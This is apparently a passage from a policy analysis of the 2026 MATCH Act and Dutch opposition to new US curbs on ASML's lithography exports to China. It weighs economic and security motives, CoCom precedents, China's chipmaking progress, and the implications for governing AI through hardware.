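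The best evidence of an economic motive is a clause in the committee version of the bill. It forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to companies from allied countries. That comparison does not involve China's military. The sponsors would not need the clause if American firms had nothing to lose, so it is economic by the test of motive. But it is a small part of the bill, since it limits only an extension of up to 60 days.

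The main provisions are harder to explain as protectionism. American toolmakers would face the same countrywide bans, and none of them makes immersion DUV machines that could replace ASML's. *Tech* (2026), a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described significant opposition to the bill in the technology industry. Under another clause in the committee version, nothing in the act should be read as ordering controls that allies do not match in practice. The sponsors seem willing to make American companies give up Chinese sales as long as foreign companies must do the same. That condition adds an economic concern about equal treatment to a security case that could be made without it.

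### The Dutch objections in 2026

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. Days earlier, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, but ASML denied this. After his talks, Sjoerdsma said that cross-border cooperation had to be voluntary and that the Netherlands should decide matters affecting "the core of our economy and our earning capacity", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

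His main objection was about sovereignty, and the government stated it more sharply as the vote approached. In November the foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Four days later the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took a similar position, saying that allies should agree on export controls together (Xinhua 2026, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*). The sovereignty objection would be just as strong if Washington's motives were purely military.

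The Dutch were also open about the economic harm. Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. NL Times, citing NOS, put the company's Chinese sales over the previous three years at €27 billion. Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because they count different things. IO+ gave the usual estimate of servicing revenue at risk as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but up to $9 billion for all Chinese sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) quoted Dassen as warning that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Based on 2025 sales, that would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. This is far more than the usual servicing estimate, so it probably includes lost machine sales.

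China could add to the cost by retaliating. In 2026 it adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might have to break Chinese rules to obey American ones. China could also restrict raw material exports to Europe.

The third Dutch objection is that the bill would not work. Sjoerdsma said export controls work best when countries "cooperate out of conviction", and his government preferred to judge licences case by case. It also feared that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. In a letter to Congress, the Dutch parliament argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

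IO+ reported that the Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, which would weaken the effect of a ban on new sales. But it also reported that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. A servicing ban could therefore hurt them long before a sales ban did. Critics of the bill reply that the factories could take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have.

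None of these Dutch objections includes Fouquet's charge that the controls are economically motivated. In its warning, Parliament even assumed that Washington wants to protect a technological lead, and argued that the bill is a bad way to do it. The Dutch government would also have struggled to make that charge, because it justified its own controls on security grounds and was openly defending Dutch income.

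Others came closer to Fouquet's view. Critics cited by IO+ pointed to the deal that let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a fee, despite Washington's security arguments. President Emmanuel Macron of France, standing beside Prime Minister Rob Jetten in Paris on 2 December, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state is "subjected to economic pressure". He did not name the United States, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). He was describing the pressure on the Netherlands, not the reason for it.

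### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Trump administration had not taken a public position at that point. American Compass, a conservative think tank, later published a letter urging House leaders to keep the chip controls in the final defence bill on grounds of "national and economic security".

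Stanciuc wrote that the bill gained support in the autumn after reports linked a former Nvidia chief executive to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The reports raised a security concern, but it has little to do with lithography machines.

Congress was due to vote in mid-December. The Dutch news agency ANP judged the measure almost certain to pass if it stayed attached to the defence bill (*Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, Dagblad010, 2026). Sjoerdsma was less sure, but said the cabinet was preparing for it. The Netherlands would have 150 days to respond, or 240 if Congress adopts the committee's deadline.

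In Paris, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said existing agreements were enough to deal with concerns about exporting advanced technology. He planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. He had also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

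## What the claim means for governing AI through its hardware

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development through the chips it needs and the machines that make them. Its supporters focus on hardware because the other ingredients of AI are hard to contain. People can copy an algorithm or a trained model in minutes, but a large model also needs thousands of physical chips, which somebody has to make, ship and power.

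Chips are still awkward to control because they are small. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of past and present export controls, cites reports that smugglers can fit chips in a shoebox and that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally under the second Trump administration.

Lithography machines are much easier to keep track of. ASML has pointed out that an EUV machine is roughly the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML builds few of them, and nobody else sells any. It also had 98.7 percent of the immersion DUV market in June 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited in ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A government that decides where ASML may sell therefore has a lot of influence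 over which countries can make advanced chips.

That influence works slowly, because factories keep the machines they already own, and imprecisely, because immersion machines are dual-use. Fouquet's claim matters here because the influence also depends on a company in the Netherlands, and the Dutch may stop cooperating if they come to see the controls as American industrial policy. It is also unclear whether controls with an economic motive would still slow Chinese AI or would mainly push China into building its own machines.

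### Whether allies accept the reason

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. It was an informal agreement, not a treaty, so it relied on each government to restrain its own exporters.

According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a fairly narrow list of controlled exports. The US later pushed to widen the list. Officials argued that civilian industry supported the Soviet army, presidents used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military. In the 1980s the US Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

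Other members asked for exceptions, thousands a year during the 1970s, and sometimes ignored the rules. The Japanese company Toshiba refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Soviet shipyards used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom members also made a complaint similar to Fouquet's, objecting to American attempts to "hide foreign policy objectives behind national security rhetoric". They suspected a political motive rather than a commercial one, but in either case an ally that doubts the official reason for a rule has less reason to enforce it.

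Longer lists may not have been the only cause of the cheating. Many of the exceptions date from the détente of the 1970s, when relations with Moscow had improved, and some of the widening of the lists came later. Allies may have relaxed mainly because they felt safer. That would still be a problem for controls on China, because the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. Lind and Mastanduno also note that the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is a major trading partner for all the countries that supply chip technology.

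Lithography is in one respect easier to control than milling machines were. Toshiba could excuse its cheating by pointing to French competitors that also cheated, but ASML has no competitors in EUV. If the EUV ban ended, the Dutch government would probably have ended it openly. Secret defection is therefore less likely, but the ban depends heavily on what one government believes.

Washington may not need to convince the Dutch of its reasons for export controls, because it can use American parts and American law to compel Dutch cooperation. US rules from October 2023 claim authority over advanced lithography equipment with any American content. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress", with American "hammers in the background". The MATCH Act would require Washington to use such pressure if its allies did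 not adopt matching controls.

The United States has tried before to force European companies to follow its sanctions, and failed. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, it extended them to European companies trading with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. Foreign manufacturers can also stop using American parts. Lind and Mastanduno blame this for much of the fall in the American share of the world satellite market, from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

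ASML would struggle to do the same soon, because its subsidiary Cymer develops and builds light sources in San Diego. Washington could therefore probably block ASML's sales for years without Dutch consent. But compute governance may also need the Dutch to investigate missing parts, check where machines have gone and share intelligence about buyers, and a government acting under duress is likely to do as little of this as it can.

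### How immersion machines make AI chips

Whatever its motive, an export control can slow a rival's AI development only if the rival lacks a good substitute for what it can no longer buy. For Chinese chipmakers without EUV, the substitute is multipatterning on immersion DUV machines.

Besides splitting a pattern across several exposures, a chipmaker can print widely spaced lines, deposit a thin film along both sides of each, and remove the original lines. This leaves two narrow lines of film in place of each printed one, though trimming them usually takes further exposures. ChinaTechNews reports that immersion machines can print features for 28-nanometre-class chips in one exposure and reach the 7-nanometre class with multipatterning.

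An example with invented numbers shows how working without EUV lowers a factory's output. Suppose a chip has 50 layers, and 20 of them are too fine for a single immersion exposure. A factory with EUV exposes each layer once, for 50 exposures. A factory without EUV exposes each of the 20 fine layers three times, so it needs 20 × 3 + 30 = 90 exposures. Each exposure, along with the etching that follows, spoils 0.5 percent of the chips that were still good, so the share of usable chips is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of exposures. Both factories can carry out 9,000 exposures a day, and 100 chips fit on a wafer.

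| | With EUV | Immersion DUV only |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposures per wafer** | 50 | 90 |
| **Wafers per day** | 180 | 100 |
| **Usable chips** | 78% | 64% |
| **Good chips per day** | about 14,000 | about 6,400 |

The factory without EUV makes fewer than half as many good chips. If each exposure spoils 2 percent instead, the totals fall to about 6,600 with EUV and 1,600 without, a quarter as many. The penalty is therefore heaviest for inexperienced factories and shrinks as their engineers improve. A factory without EUV can also make up the difference with more machines. In the example, it would need 2.2 times the exposure capacity in the first case and four times in the second. So the number of immersion machines China owns affects how many AI chips it can make, even if they are all old models.

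SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way, and by 2025 it had also used DUV machines to make some 5-nanometre-class chips, according to Lind and Mastanduno, though the share of chips that worked was much lower than at TSMC. Three people quoted in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) said export restrictions had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has argued that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. He discussed this work in The AI Policy Podcast episode *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* (2025).

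Having fewer or weaker chips does not make a country's AI models worse by the same proportion. Chinese companies link many weaker chips together, which uses more electricity and loses some efficiency. One expert cited by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, to match 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts compared to OpenAI's, although it had trained the model on far fewer and less advanced chips. Those chips were Nvidia's, so DeepSeek's success is little evidence of how good SMIC's chips are. But it does suggest that hardware controls raise the cost of an AI model more than they limit how good it can be.

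### Whether tighter controls backfire

Instead of tighter controls, Fouquet favors what he calls a generation gap, in which China can buy older machines but not the newest ones. In a September 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he repeated his warning that excessive restrictions would speed up Chinese competition. According to *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the interview, he said such restrictions make people feel hopeless, which drives them to develop their own technology.

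A ban could plausibly help Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers who have no alternative. A Chinese factory that can buy a reliable ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested domestic one. Without customers, Chinese toolmakers earn less and learn less about how their machines fail. According to Zhang, Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment was still strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond.

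However, multipatterning makes the gap between the chips, which is the gap that matters for AI, much smaller than the generation gap between the machines. A government that sells China older immersion machines to discourage Chinese toolmakers also helps Chinese factories make AI chips.

#### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen, whose team included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had struggled most to obtain optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

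ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines didn't reach the market until 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they have a working design to copy. But a machine that makes a few working chips in 2030 would still need much more work before it could run reliably in a factory.

Reports from October 2026 leave it unclear how close China is to building its own EUV machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt EUV light source presented by the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver hundreds of watts. Langdao Silex said it was three to five years from commercial production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn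 Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Impressive Chinese progress would also help Fouquet's argument against tighter controls, so Beijing's announcements are poor evidence for that argument.

The prototype is also awkward for Fouquet because it imitates an EUV machine, which he agrees with withholding from China. If denying China a technology makes it develop that technology faster, the EUV ban should have backfired too. His best defence is that EUV is so difficult that the ban delays China by many years even if China tries harder, whereas China could replace immersion DUV sooner, so a ban on it would cause a shorter delay.

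#### Immersion machines and self-reliance

In July 2026, news reports said China had begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named a Shanghai company, Aishengna, as leading the work. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

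That forecast may still be right about scale. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put ASML's output at about 130 a year. It is also unclear how the Chinese machines will perform in daily production. Ahn told Jo that an earlier Chinese DUV machine had attracted attention a few years before, but that he had yet to hear of any factory using it for mass production.

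China developed these machines while ASML was still selling it older immersion models, so continued sales did not prevent a domestic competitor. This supports the main objection to Fouquet's argument, which is that China wants to be self-reliant whatever foreigners sell it. In 2019, Beijing began its drive to recruit chip experts working abroad. One person involved in the EUV project told Reuters that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains". If that is the aim, China will use ASML's machines only until it can replace them.

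Fouquet could reply that the sales were already restricted and that Chinese companies had good reason to expect more rules. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have advanced if their customers had been sure they could buy from ASML. China may have aimed for self-reliance all along, but the controls could still have made the effort better funded and more urgent.

China's stockpiling of DUV machines supports parts of both arguments. It shows that Chinese factories prefer foreign machines when they can get them, as Fouquet's argument requires. But the state was paying for domestic replacements at the same time, so the purchases also gave Chinese toolmakers time to catch up. Lind and Mastanduno blame the stockpiling partly on timing, because Washington announced its controls before its allies announced theirs, and Chinese companies bought what they could in between. A long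 public argument over a restriction gives buyers the same opportunity, since they know it may be coming and can still buy.

The most direct evidence on whether export controls backfire comes from the people Reuters interviewed about the Shenzhen project, who said the restrictions had for years slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency in chips. The backfire argument predicts the opposite. These sources were few and anonymous, but well placed to know. Controls may make China more determined to build its own machines while also depriving it of the parts and experience it needs. So far the second effect seems to have been larger, at least for EUV.

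How much this matters for AI depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. Someone who expects them within a few years should care mainly about how much the controls delay China now. Over twenty years, a successful Chinese toolmaker would matter more, because it would end ASML's monopoly and with it the best opportunity to govern AI through lithography. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls on such bottlenecks work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

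### What tracking and servicing can show

In June 2026 Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component specially designed for one. It argued that nobody could move such a large machine unnoticed or run it without ASML's knowledge. Senior US officials, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but would not provide evidence. Gore-Langton reported that no evidence had become public.

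ASML's argument is strong for complete machines because it knows which customers bought them and its engineers visit regularly. A missing machine would therefore be hard to hide. But outsiders have to trust ASML's records unless a government inspects the machines.

Tracking complete machines also reveals little about where parts go. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. By June 2026, a machine producing EUV light had existed in China for more than a year, although ASML had never shipped one there. It is unclear whether Lutnick was referring to this prototype, but his suspicion and ASML's denial could both be correct. To rule out a home-built machine, governments would also have to track spare parts and retired equipment, including the older lithography equipment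 still being auctioned in China in October 2025.

Even a perfect record of where the machines are would not show what they make. An owner can keep an immersion machine in the factory named on its licence and use it to make AI chips instead of the promised car chips. Detecting this would require information about the factory's production, and the outsiders most likely to see any of it are the engineers who service the equipment.

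The strongest version of ASML's argument for continuing to service machines in China is that its engineers can at least confirm that a machine is still where it should be, and may notice how heavily the factory uses it and for what kind of work. A servicing ban would end their visits, and once Chinese engineers could maintain the machines without ASML, Washington could no longer use the threat of a ban.

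But ASML regards how its machines are used as the government's responsibility. If its engineers don't look for military or AI production, or don't report it, their visits do more to protect ASML's technology than any country's security. Servicing also brings spare parts into China, where, according to Reuters, a team of about 100 recent graduates was taking lithography components apart to copy them. The Dutch government could let ASML keep servicing the machines on condition that it reports where they are and how they are used, and takes away the parts it replaces. Chinese customers might refuse those terms, but they would then have to run the machines without ASML's help.
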